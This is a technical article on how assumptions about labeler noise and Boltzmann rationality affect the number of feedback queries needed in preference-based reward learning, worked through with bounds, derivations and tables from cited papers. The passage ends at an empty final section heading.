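# How assumptions about labeler noise and rationality change the number of feedback queries a learner needs

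## What a query bound counts and what it assumes about the labeler

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks nobody has a formula for what they want. An engineer can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, for example, but could not write a function that scores it. A person can instead supply the reward, either by judging single actions as good or bad or by saying which of two attempts is better. Developers of large language models do this with pairs of written responses and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

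Human answers cost far more than the agent's own practice. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) cites experiments in which agents learned complex tasks from 100 to 1,000 questions and about a million steps in the environment. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) notes that OpenAI's language model InstructGPT learned from only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, while its base model learned from internet-scale text. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the trainer may buy the true label for only a fixed fraction of prompts. For the rest, an aggregation rule computes a substitute label from the model's own responses.

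The labeler (also called the teacher, expert, annotator or oracle) answers the learner's questions, and each question counts as one query. Query complexity is the number of queries sufficient or necessary to reach a stated accuracy ε with at most a small probability δ of failure. Every theorem about query complexity depends on a model of how the labeler errs.

### Queries, environment steps and regret

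Kong and Yang's algorithm separates interacting with the environment from querying the labeler. The agent first explores without any reward and records the state-action pairs it encounters. The algorithm then selects the recorded pairs on which the candidate models of the labeler still disagree most and asks the labeler whether each is good or bad. It fits a model to the answers and plans a policy from the recorded experience, without further interaction with the environment.

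The number of practice episodes in their theorem grows as 1/ε², so halving the policy's permitted shortfall, ε, roughly quadruples the practice. The number of queries does not depend on ε. Up to constants and logarithms, it is H·dim²/Δ², where H is the number of steps in an episode, dim measures how complicated the labeler's answers can be, and Δ measures how far those answers are from coin tosses. ε is absent because, under their assumptions, this many queries make the learned labels right on every recorded pair, except with probability δ. Improving the policy then requires better knowledge of how the environment behaves, which comes from practice without more queries. In their simulations, with Δ at 0.05, a policy within 0.01 of the best possible took about 2,000 environment steps and about 150 queries. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses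 practice to learn about the environment and queries to learn the reward, with comparisons between whole trajectories, and the exploratory data can then be used for several different rewards.

Sometimes the learner's performance during learning matters too, as when a recommender system serves real users while it learns their tastes. Regret measures this performance as the total reward the best policy would have received over all rounds, minus the total the learner's policies received. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) count both regret and queries in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. In each round, the learner sees a situation, picks two actions, and decides whether to request a comparison between them. A learner that never requests one uses no queries but may keep choosing bad actions indefinitely.

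Wu and Sun quantify the trade-off between regret and queries in reinforcement learning. Over T rounds, their algorithm can keep regret on the order of T^(1−s) with on the order of T^(2s) queries, for any exponent s from 0 to 1/2. With a million rounds, and ignoring constants, s = 1/2 gives regret of about 1,000 but allows a query in every round. Lowering s to 1/4 reduces the queries to about 1,000 and raises regret to about 32,000. A lower bound they take from Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off as T grows. Two theorems can therefore both guarantee few queries while allowing very different losses during learning.

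An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm needs at most a given number of queries on every problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound applies to all algorithms, and means that each one needs at least a given number of queries on some problem that meets the assumptions. When the two bounds match, they settle the query complexity for that class of problems. The bounds in Sekhari and colleagues' paper nearly match. Both grow as one over the square of the gap between the best action and the next best, though their other factors differ.

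When an assumption about the labeler turns out to be false, a lower bound still holds, but an upper bound may not. Dropping the assumption enlarges the class of labelers the learner might face. The larger class still contains the hard problems behind the lower bound, but the upper bound's guarantee covers only the original class.

### The labeler as a list of probabilities

Nearly all of this work models the labeler as a list of probabilities, one for each possible question. Kong and Yang write f*(z) for the probability that the labeler answers "good" when asked about the state-action pair z. Each time the learner asks about z, the answer is an independent draw with that probability. The probabilities don't depend on earlier answers, fatigue or the order of the questions.

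For comparisons, researchers usually also tie the probabilities to a hidden reward. The probability that the labeler prefers one option to another rises with the gap in reward between them, most often along the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this dependence on the gap alone a standard assumption and conclude from it that comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level. They also describe feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous across annotators, which is considerably more complicated than one list of probabilities.

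The margin Δ of a question is the distance between one half and the probability that the labeler answers it correctly. A question the labeler gets right 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3, and one they get right 55% of the time has a margin of 0.05.

### How many answers settle one question

Suppose the learner may put the same yes-or-no question n times, that the answers are independent, and that each is right with probability 1/2 + Δ. It takes the majority. On average a share 1/2 + Δ of the answers is right, so the majority errs only if the observed share falls short of its average by Δ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability of that event to exp(−2nΔ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

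n = log(1/δ) / (2Δ²),

with natural logarithms here and below.

For δ = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so the 80% labeler needs 17 answers and the 55% labeler needs about 600. The count is 36 times larger because the margin is six times smaller. The count grows much more slowly with the certainty required. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.25% only doubles it, because δ is inside a logarithm.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of answers needed. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities shows that seven answers suffice for the 80% labeler and about 270 for the 55% labeler. The ratio between the two counts stays nearly the same, though, and the lower bounds explain why it cannot change much.

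The explanation runs through the information in a single answer. Let p = 1/2 − Δ be the probability of an error, and suppose "yes" is in fact correct. By Bayes' rule a "yes" from the labeler multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by (1−p)/p, and a "no" divides them by the same number. On the logarithmic scale an answer therefore moves the learner one step of length log((1−p)/p), forwards with probability 1−p and backwards with probability p. The average progress per answer is

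D_KL(p‖1−p) = (1−2p) · log((1−p)/p).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of the labeler's answers when "yes" is correct and the distribution when "no" is correct. The divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It measures how fast evidence accumulates that the outcomes come from P rather than Q.

For small margins the divergence is close to 8Δ², the product of two factors that each shrink roughly in proportion to Δ. A labeler who is nearly guessing therefore slows the learner in two ways. The factor 1−2p equals 2Δ, so forward steps barely outnumber backward ones, and the logarithm is about 4Δ, so each step is short.

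Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, turn this into a lower bound. Their proof, simplified to a single question, compares two worlds that differ only in the correct answer. A rule that is seldom wrong must usually conclude "yes" in one world and "no" in the other, so the records of answers must differ between them. Each answer adds D_KL to the divergence between the records, which totals m·D_KL when the rule uses m answers on average. In at least one of the worlds, the rule therefore errs with probability at least ¼·exp(−m·D_KL). Keeping the error probability to at most δ thus requires asking the question at least log(1/(4δ))/D_KL times on average, even for a learner that decides after each answer whether to continue.

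Stopping early does reduce the number of queries. Zhu and colleagues describe a procedure, CheckBit, that starts from even odds, updates them by Bayes' rule after each answer, and stops once either answer has a probability of at least 1−δ. It stops when one answer leads by three with the 80% labeler, or by fifteen with the 55% labeler. The table compares its guarantee with the other two counts for δ = 0.05.

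| Labeler is right | Margin Δ | Majority vote (Hoeffding) | CheckBit, average at most | Lower bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 600 | 150 | 80 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 15,000 | 3,700 | 2,000 |

A cleverer method reduces the number of queries by a factor of about four here, while the margin can change it from single figures to thousands. CheckBit also needs to know p to update correctly, and a learner planning a majority vote needs at least a lower bound on Δ. A wrong guess about the labeler therefore affects the calculation before the first query.

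The divergence also enters the bound when the learner chooses among several options. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) prove similar information-theoretic lower bounds for finding the best options from noisy samples with error probability at most δ. Zhu and colleagues give a method for finding the largest of n numbers through comparisons that are each wrong with probability p. It uses n·log(1/δ)/D_KL queries when δ is small, and they show that no method does better to leading order. The earlier lower bound for this task, from 1994, had only log((1−p)/p) in the denominator, so it grew as 1/Δ and understated how many queries a weak labeler requires.

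A query count proportional to n would be impractical for an agent that meets millions of states. Reward learners avoid it by generalising. They assume that the answers to different questions are related, so that a few answers determine the rest. Kong and Yang measure how far answers generalise with the eluder dimension, written "dim" in their query bound. It is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which no answer follows from the earlier ones. If the labeler's probabilities depend on d known features in a linear or logistic way, the dimension is of order d, however many states there are. The bound's 1/Δ² has the same form as in the majority vote, and their simulations support at least the direction of this dependence. With the number of queries fixed, the policy's average error fell from 0.05 to 0.02 to 0.005 as they raised Δ from 0.02 to 0.05 to 0.1.

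### Four assumptions

Simulated labelers in such experiments obey the model by construction, but people may not. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used synthetic labels in its main experiments and preferences from human crowd workers in an additional test. No method predicted the human preferences well, and none did better by choosing its queries than by drawing them at random. The test does not show why, and it pooled many annotators although the method was built for one. The result is still reason enough to examine the assumptions behind the theorems, and most of the bounds rest on four.

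1. The more probable answer is the correct one. A majority vote finds out what the labeler usually says, and only this assumption makes that the truth. Kong and Yang secure it by definition, since in their model an action is good exactly when the labeler calls it good more than half the time. A bias that makes the labeler approve of bad backflips more often than not would break it.

2. Errors are fresh, so that asking again brings a new and independent chance of a right answer. Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, spell this out for their own model and list noise "without resampling" as a separate one. In reward learning, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) has the matching condition that answers are independent of one another once the reward is given. A labeler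 who misreads the same clip in the same way every time would break it.

3. The answer model is realizable, which means that the true answer probabilities belong to the family of models the learner fits. Sekhari and colleagues also require that preferences be transitive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which proves both upper and lower bounds, concedes that realizability may hold only approximately for large neural policies. A labeler who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would break it for every model built on a reward, because no reward function can produce that circle.

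4. Near ties are absent or rare. Kong and Yang's main theorem rules them out through bounded noise, a minimum margin on every question; the weaker Tsybakov condition lets small margins occur so long as they are uncommon. Sekhari and colleagues can do without a minimum gap, at the price of an extra term that grows with the number of rounds in which the best two actions nearly tie. A learner that has become good enough to offer the labeler two almost equally good attempts, round after round, would break it.

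## The Boltzmann-rational labeler and how much each answer tells

The margin of a question, which the majority-vote calculation took as given, depends on the options. People err more often when comparing two similar clips than when comparing a good clip with a terrible one. Reward learning usually models this with Boltzmann rationality, a choice rule whose formula comes from statistical physics.

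Suppose a labeler chooses from a set C of options, and option c has reward r(c). A Boltzmann-rational labeler picks c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the choices follow the reward. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches one. The set C can also contain every route along which a person might guide a robot's arm, and then the same formula describes demonstrations.

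With only two options, whose rewards differ by g, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its top gives

P(first option) = 1/(1 + exp(−βg)) = σ(βg).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the logistic function. For a gap of g, the odds of a correct answer are exp(βg) to one. At β = 1, a labeler is right 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

### Two justifications for the formula

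One argument for the Boltzmann model starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a labeler is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many distributions over the options have that average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out of them, which maximises −Σ P(c)·log P(c), because any other would build in knowledge we don't have. Maximising this under a constraint on the average reward, with β as the Lagrange multiplier, gives the Boltzmann formula, log P(c) = β·r(c) + constant. A larger shortfall ε corresponds to a smaller β.

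The argument from satisficing and maximum entropy fixes β for one set of options at a time. A labeler who tolerates an average loss of 0.1 on every question can err 10% of the time when the gap is 1, which corresponds to β = 2.2. When the gap is 2, they can err only 5% of the time, and β is 1.5. When the gap is 0.2, they can guess at random, and β is 0. A theorem that uses the same β for every question therefore assumes more than satisficing and maximum entropy.

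The other argument is economists' random-utility model, in which the labeler perceives each option's reward with some noise added and picks the option that seems best. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. (The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest value in a big sample.) If u is the perceived reward of option c, then exp(−βu) is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate exp(β·r(c)), and the option with the highest u has the shortest wait. Because the waits are independent, the probability that an option has the shortest one is its rate divided by the sum of all the options' rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

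The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that the noise has the same size for every option and is independent across options. If two of three equally good options are copies of each other, a labeler would presumably misjudge both copies in the same way. The formula still gives each option a probability of one third, so adding the copy lowers the other option's probability from one half to one third.

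The Gumbel shape of the noise is also a choice. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses Gaussian noise, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. After rescaling, the two curves differ by about one percentage point at most, and few datasets could distinguish them. But their predicted error rates differ greatly on lopsided comparisons, such as one where the logistic curve predicts five errors in 100,000 answers and the matching normal curve predicts about two in a billion.

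### Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the reward

In the Bradley-Terry formula, β and g appear only as a product. A labeler with β = 2 therefore gives each answer with the same probability as a labeler with β = 1 whose rewards are twice as large, and a learner cannot tell them apart from any number of comparisons. Adding a constant to all rewards also leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, so a learner can at best recover β·r(c) plus an unknown constant.

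Researchers set the scale by convention. Houlsby and colleagues rescale the reward so that comparison noise has a standard deviation of one, and many papers simply set β to one. Liu and colleagues recommend either imposing a normalisation or interpreting the learned reward only as a ranking.

The convention doesn't affect rankings, but it matters when the reward is weighed against something else. Developers of language models typically maximise the learned reward minus τ times a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. Doubling the learned reward has the same effect as halving τ, so if one team's labelers answer twice as sharply as another's, its model will depart further from the earlier version unless the team adjusts τ.

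When several labelers share one reward function, a learner can infer the ratios between their β values from their answers, because the reward gap is the same for all of them and cancels. The learner still can't infer a factor common to all the β values.

### Learning which option is better

Take the majority vote over n answers again, now with β in place of a fixed margin. Count each right answer as +1 and each wrong one as −1, and let S be the total. The majority fails only if S is zero or negative. In that event exp(−tS) is at least one for any positive t, so the probability of failure is at most the average of exp(−tS). With independent answers that are right with probability p = σ(βg), this average is (p·exp(−t) + (1−p)·exp(t))ⁿ. It is smallest at t = βg/2, which gives

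P(majority fails) ≤ (2·√(p(1−p)))ⁿ = (1/cosh(βg/2))ⁿ.

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh(x) = (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2, equals one at zero and increases as x moves away from zero, so a higher β lowers the bound for any nonzero gap g. Setting the bound equal to δ gives n = log(1/δ)/log cosh(βg/2).

For a labeler close to guessing, log cosh(βg/2) is roughly (βg)²/8, so the learner needs about

n ≈ 8·log(1/δ)/(βg)²

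answers. This agrees with the earlier count from Hoeffding's inequality, because the margin is then about βg/4. Halving β quadruples the cost, and so does halving the gap. Once βg is large, the count shrinks until a single answer is enough.

### Learning how much better

Some decisions depend on more than the order of the options. Suppose outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C. A safe action always leads to B, while a risky one leads to A or C with equal probability. The risky action is better on average only if A beats B by more than B beats C. However many times an errorless labeler compares the three outcomes, the answers reveal only their order, so the learner can't tell which action is better.

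A labeler who sometimes errs gives the size of the gap away through the frequency of the errors. Statisticians measure how much with the Fisher information. For a yes-or-no answer it is the squared slope of the answer probability, as a function of g, divided by the variance of the answer, p(1−p). The slope is β·σ′(βg), and the logistic curve has the convenient property that σ′ = σ(1−σ), which is again the variance. One factor cancels, which leaves

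information per answer = β²·σ′(βg).

After n answers, the standard error of a good estimate of g is about one over the square root of n times this quantity.

Raising β increases the factor β², because the answer probability responds more sharply to the gap. But it also moves the labeler towards the flat end of the curve, where the other factor, σ′, shrinks almost as fast as exp(−βg). The best β for a given gap maximizes the product of the two. Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives βg·tanh(βg/2) = 2, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, so βg ≈ 2.4. At that point the labeler is right about 92% of the time.

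The table shows both tasks for a gap of 1. The third column uses the majority-vote bound with δ = 0.05, and the last column gives the number of answers needed for a standard error of 0.1, a tenth of the gap.

| β | Labeler is right | Answers to learn which is better | Information per answer about the gap | Answers to learn the gap to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 385 | 0.015 | 6,500 |
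| 0.5 | 62% | 97 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 25 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 6 | 0.439 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2 | 0.166 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 0.005 | 22,000 |

The sixth row is only a rough guide, because the learner would expect just one error in 22,000 answers from that labeler. The estimate would depend on that one error and on the logistic curve being right about very rare mistakes. If the noise were Gaussian, the same labeler would almost never make that error. The slope σ′ also matters for whole reward models, because the curvature constant κ in their query bounds is the inverse of σ′ at the largest possible gap.

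### When a less rational labeler is the better one to ask

The peak in the table implies that a learner with several labelers should sometimes choose a more error-prone one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) builds an algorithm on this idea. The reward of an item is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights. All labelers share the same weights, but each has their own β, which the learner knows. At each step the algorithm draws two items at random and calculates, for each labeler, how accurate the distribution would be on average after that labeler's answer. It asks the labeler with the highest expected accuracy and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The algorithm measures accuracy by either the mean squared error of the weights or the log loss, which is low when the distribution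 puts a high density on the true weights.

Barnett and colleagues prove that the belief converges to the true weights as the number of random queries goes to infinity, provided every β is positive and finite. Each answer adds evidence for the true weights over any other weights, on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities the two predict. This divergence is positive whenever those probabilities differ, so belief in the wrong weights falls to zero. At β = 0, every set of weights predicts that both answers are equally likely, so the divergence is zero. As β goes to infinity, the divergence also goes to zero whenever both sets of weights favour the same item, which is why the proof excludes an errorless labeler.

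The theorem doesn't give a rate, so it doesn't establish that less rational labelers speed up learning. Barnett and colleagues rely on numerical calculations with a bell-shaped belief for that claim. The labeler with the highest β is the most informative if the belief is very broad, or if it is centred on zero, so that the learner doesn't know which item is better. If the belief is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero, the learner is already nearly sure which item is better, and for some such beliefs a labeler with β near 1 is the most informative.

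They also simulate restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant has three features (cleanliness, spiciness and whether it is vegan-friendly), the weights lie between −10 and 10, and 21 labelers have β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 queries, repeated with 100 random sets of weights, choosing the labeler by expected accuracy clearly beat always asking the one with the highest β. It also beat choosing a labeler at random and always using β = 1. The algorithm chose labelers with lower β as learning progressed, because it moved from learning the direction of the gaps to learning their size.

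The effect of these β values depends on the reward scale. The ranges in the simulation imply a typical reward gap of about 30 between two random restaurants. At that gap, even the labeler with β = 0.2 errs only about once in 400 comparisons, and the labeler with β = 4 practically never errs. The informative errors must therefore come mostly from the minority of pairs with small gaps. The experiment supports asking a slightly fallible labeler rather than a practically infallible one, but it does not support seeking out people who are often wrong.

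*Human irrationality* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from observed behaviour. It found that some kinds and amounts of irrationality improved reward inference in three simulated environments. It also proves that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals something. Both results require a learner that knows the correct model of the errors. Barnett and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, along with constant β values, linear rewards and the absence of systematic bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

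A labeler's errors are also much less useful when the learner can design its own questions. Suppose it can add a bonus of known reward h to the worse option. The labeler then responds to the difference g − h, and the information per answer becomes β²·σ′(β(g − h)). When h is close to g, this is about β²/4, which grows without limit as β increases. An errorless labeler reveals whether g is larger than h, so by repeatedly placing h in the middle of the remaining range, the learner can narrow that range about a thousandfold in ten answers. Barnett and colleagues draw their pairs at random to isolate the choice of labeler, so their learner cannot search this way.

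### Which question is worth asking

To choose among questions, a learner needs a measure that covers direction and size at once. The usual one is expected information gain. Let θ stand for the unknown reward and y for the labeler's answer. The gain of a question is the average drop in the entropy of the learner's belief about θ once it hears y. As the derivation in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out, this drop is the average logarithm of the belief in θ after the answer divided by the belief before it. By Bayes' rule that ratio equals P(y|θ)/P(y), and splitting the logarithm gives

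gain = H[y] − average over θ of H[y|θ],

where H is entropy, in bits. H[y] is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The average of H[y|θ] is the labeler's own randomness, which would remain even if the learner knew the reward.

Houlsby and colleagues proposed this form because it is easy to compute. The learner needs only the entropies of a yes-or-no answer, not a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. The averages still have no exact formula for logistic comparisons. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) approximates the predicted probability by σ(m/√(1 + πs²/8)), where m and s² are the mean and variance of the learner's belief about the gap, so a larger variance moves the prediction closer to one half.

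Consider a learner that finds two reward functions equally plausible and has four questions to choose from.

| Question | First option wins under reward 1 | Under reward 2 | Uncertainty of the answer | Labeler's randomness | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Known winner | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Unknown winner, small gap | 55% | 45% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
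| Unknown winner, large gap | 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The learner is maximally unsure of the answer in three of the four cases, but those answers provide very different amounts of information. An answer about the known tie provides none, because both reward functions give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. When the winner is unknown, a large gap makes an answer about a hundred times as informative as a small gap does. A learner that considered only its uncertainty about the answer would rate these three questions equally. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this shortcut is valid when the noise is the same for every question, as in some regression problems. In classification, it can make a learner keep asking the questions with the noisiest answers.

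### Easy questions for the labeler

A similar shortcut in robotics, called volume removal, selects the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the largest share of the candidate reward functions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the labeler two identical trajectories is an optimal question by this criterion. With two options, the score depends only on the predicted probability of each answer, and it is highest when both answers are equally likely, as they are when the options are identical. The paper attributes the method's practical success to the optimiser's failure to find this useless global optimum, since it usually stops at a local one first.

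Their example is a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate. It considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, and volume removal has it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. An errorless labeler's answer would cut the range in half, but a person could hardly tell the two speeds apart. If the user prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, comparing 2 with 8 also splits the range at 5, but for most ideals the gap in reward is far larger, so the answer is more reliable. Information gain favours such a question because it subtracts the randomness in the labeler's answer, so it needs no separate term for how easy a question is.

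The calculation is no harder than for volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also show that, with a finite set of candidate questions and exact calculations, a learner that chooses one question at a time without planning ahead gets a share 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence after log(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95%, that is about three times as many. They also subtract a penalty for each question and show that the learner should stop when no remaining question has a gain above its penalty. To use this rule, someone must decide how many bits a minute of the labeler's time is worth. In their simulations, robots learned faster from these questions than from volume removal, and in their study, users working with a real Fetch robot found these questions easier.

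A single β per labeler may still be too coarse, because people attend to some features of an option and overlook others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. If a user watching a robot carry coffee ignores its distance from the laptop, the β for that feature is zero. The learner then knows that the user will choose at random between two trajectories that differ only in that distance, so asking the user to compare them yields no information.

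The robot uses this model to revise its starting belief, discarding what it learned from earlier demonstrations about features the user neglected, so that it is most uncertain about those features. It can also tell the user which of them to look at. Averaged over 20 simulated configurations, the revised belief alone raised the reward of the robot's choices by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information-gain queries. In a study with 12 participants, the revised belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they helped more together. The participants received correct information about which features the demonstrations had neglected, but a deployed robot would have to infer this.

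As the per-feature model predicts, directing a labeler's attention to one feature yields an answer with no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. In the simulations, the standard method levelled off at a lower level of performance with explanations that directed attention this way than without them.

### Why near ties can still deserve queries

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from what looks like the opposite advice, that near ties are the most informative pairs to query. Much of the conflict disappears once one distinguishes a pair that is known to be nearly tied from one whose gap the learner has estimated as small but still knows poorly. Their greedy algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the gap of every pair and queries the pair with the largest value of

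half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

A pair scores highly only if its interval reaches well to both sides of zero. Identical options have an interval of zero width, so the learner never queries them while any direction remains in doubt. A pair whose interval lies entirely above zero has a negative score, even if the interval is wide, because its winner is already clear.

Zhao and Jun want the learned reward to rank every pair in a fixed collection correctly, however small the gap, so their learner must eventually settle the small-gap question in the table. A learner that maximises information gain would put that question off for as long as it had more informative ones, because each answer gives only 0.007 bits. A learner judged by the quality of its policy can often leave the question alone, since ranking such a pair wrongly loses little reward.

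They illustrate the saving with d pairs that share no features, so an answer about one gives no information about the rest. One pair has a small gap ε, and the others have gaps of 1. A common method from experimental design always queries the pair with the widest interval, so it spreads its queries almost evenly until the hardest pair is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² queries. The greedy algorithm drops each pair once it is settled and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² queries. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200 queries instead of 10,000.

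In the proof, with β set to one, a pair with gap g needs about 1/(g²·σ′(g)) answers, up to a constant and a logarithm. This is the number needed to learn the *size* of the gap to within a fixed percentage, although the goal is only to learn its direction, because the method estimates the gap and waits until the confidence interval excludes zero. Above a gap of 2.4, the number of answers rises again as the gap grows, while a majority vote would need fewer and fewer.

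The same discrepancy appears when Zhao and Jun compare the main term of the upper bound for their more elaborate algorithm with a lower bound for all algorithms. Apart from constants and logarithms, the ratio between the two is at most 1/(8·σ′(B)), where B is the largest gap in the collection. This limit is 1.6 for B = 2.4, 19 for B = 5 and about 2,800 for B = 10. The upper bound is therefore close to optimal when no comparison is very lopsided. For larger gaps, the theorem does not show how much of the ratio comes from inefficiency in the algorithm and how much comes from the proof.

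Zhao and Jun tested the greedy algorithm on human comparisons of chatbot responses collected by the AI company Anthropic. They trained only a linear reward on top of a frozen language model, requesting labels in batches of 50, and report higher accuracy on held-out pairs than five other selection methods, averaged over 50 runs. They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the picks with two other reward models. The results favoured their method over all five others, though some confidence intervals included zero. The dataset has one fixed label per pair, so the test could not check whether asking the same question again would give an independent answer.

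The test of the more elaborate algorithm used synthetic labelers who obey the logistic model. Of 100 pairs, 60 had gaps between 0.61 and 1.00, and 40 had gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09, where the labeler is right only 51% or 52% of the time. At both reported budgets, 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm had settled more pairs than any other method tested, by a criterion that compares each estimated gap with its estimated uncertainty. Always querying the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse. The labels went to the 40 hard pairs, whose features were all closely related, and gave too little information about the other features to settle many of the easy pairs.

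## Reward scale and the exponential constant in Bradley-Terry bounds

At a reward gap of 10, Zhao and Jun's upper bound could exceed the lower bound by a factor of about 2,800, although a labeler with β = 1 errs only about once in 22,000 comparisons at that gap. Most papers fix β at one, so a more accurate labeler appears in their theorems as a wider range of rewards. In many of those theorems, the number of queries grows exponentially with the range, so the guarantee weakens as the labeler becomes more accurate.

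The growth comes from the curvature constant κ, the largest inverse slope of the logistic curve over all pairs of options:

κ = max 1/σ′(g), where σ′(g) = 1/(exp(g) + 2 + exp(−g)).

If rewards lie between −S and S, the gap g can reach 2S, and κ is then about exp(2S). κ is 9.5 for S = 1, and Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that it exceeds 22,000 for S = 5.

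### Dividing by the slope

Comparisons give a learner direct evidence about answer probabilities, and it has to convert these into rewards. Let g be the true gap between two options and ĝ the learner's estimate. By the mean value theorem there is a point ξ between g and ĝ such that

σ(ĝ) − σ(g) = σ′(ξ)·(ĝ − g),

and therefore

|ĝ − g| = |σ(ĝ) − σ(g)| / σ′(ξ) ≤ κ·|σ(ĝ) − σ(g)|.

For a near tie, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is 1/4, so an error of 0.01 in the probability causes an error of 0.04 in the reward gap. At a reward gap of 10, the curve is so flat that an error of only 0.00001 in the probability causes an error of about 0.2 in the gap.

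Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in a probability estimated from n answers at roughly 1/√n. A proof that multiplies this bound by κ to get the error in the reward guarantees an error of at most ε only after about κ²/ε² answers. For S = 5, κ² is nearly 500 million.

Part of that query requirement comes from the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variance. The variance of a logistic answer is σ′(g), which is far smaller when one answer is much more likely than the other. The typical error in the estimated probability is √(σ′(g)/n), and dividing by the slope σ′(g) gives a typical error in g of 1/√(n·σ′(g)). About κ/ε² answers are therefore enough, which agrees with the Fisher information. This number still grows exponentially, but the exponent is half as large.

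### From logistic bandits to dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and observes which one the labeler prefers. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define the regret of a round as the reward of the best option minus the average reward of the two picked. They report that when the reward is a linear function of d features, the algorithms of Saha (2021) and Bengs and colleagues (2022) have regret of order κd√T over T rounds. The average regret per round is then κd/√T, which falls to ε after κ²d²/ε² comparisons. For S = 5, ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about five trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

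The same difficulty arose earlier in logistic bandits, where the learner shows one option at a time and receives a "yes" with probability σ(reward), as when a website shows an advertisement and records whether the visitor clicks. A 2010 analysis by Filippi and colleagues bounded the slope of σ by its smallest value everywhere and obtained a regret of order κ√T. Faury and colleagues (2020) and Abeille and colleagues (2021) instead used the slope at the options the learner actually shows. Abeille and colleagues' bound is of order d·√(σ′\*·T) + κ, where σ′\* is the slope at the best option. Here κ is a separate term that does not grow with T, whereas in the older bound it multiplied √T.

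A flat curve even lowers the main term of this bound, because these papers measure regret in clicks, and a sizeable error in the reward hardly changes the number of clicks where the curve is flat. Reward learning measures regret in reward, so it doesn't get this benefit. However, a dueling learner that has found the best option can compare it with itself or with something almost as good, and the curve's slope is 1/4 at a reward gap of zero, whatever the reward scale.

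### Why a weak opponent teaches so little

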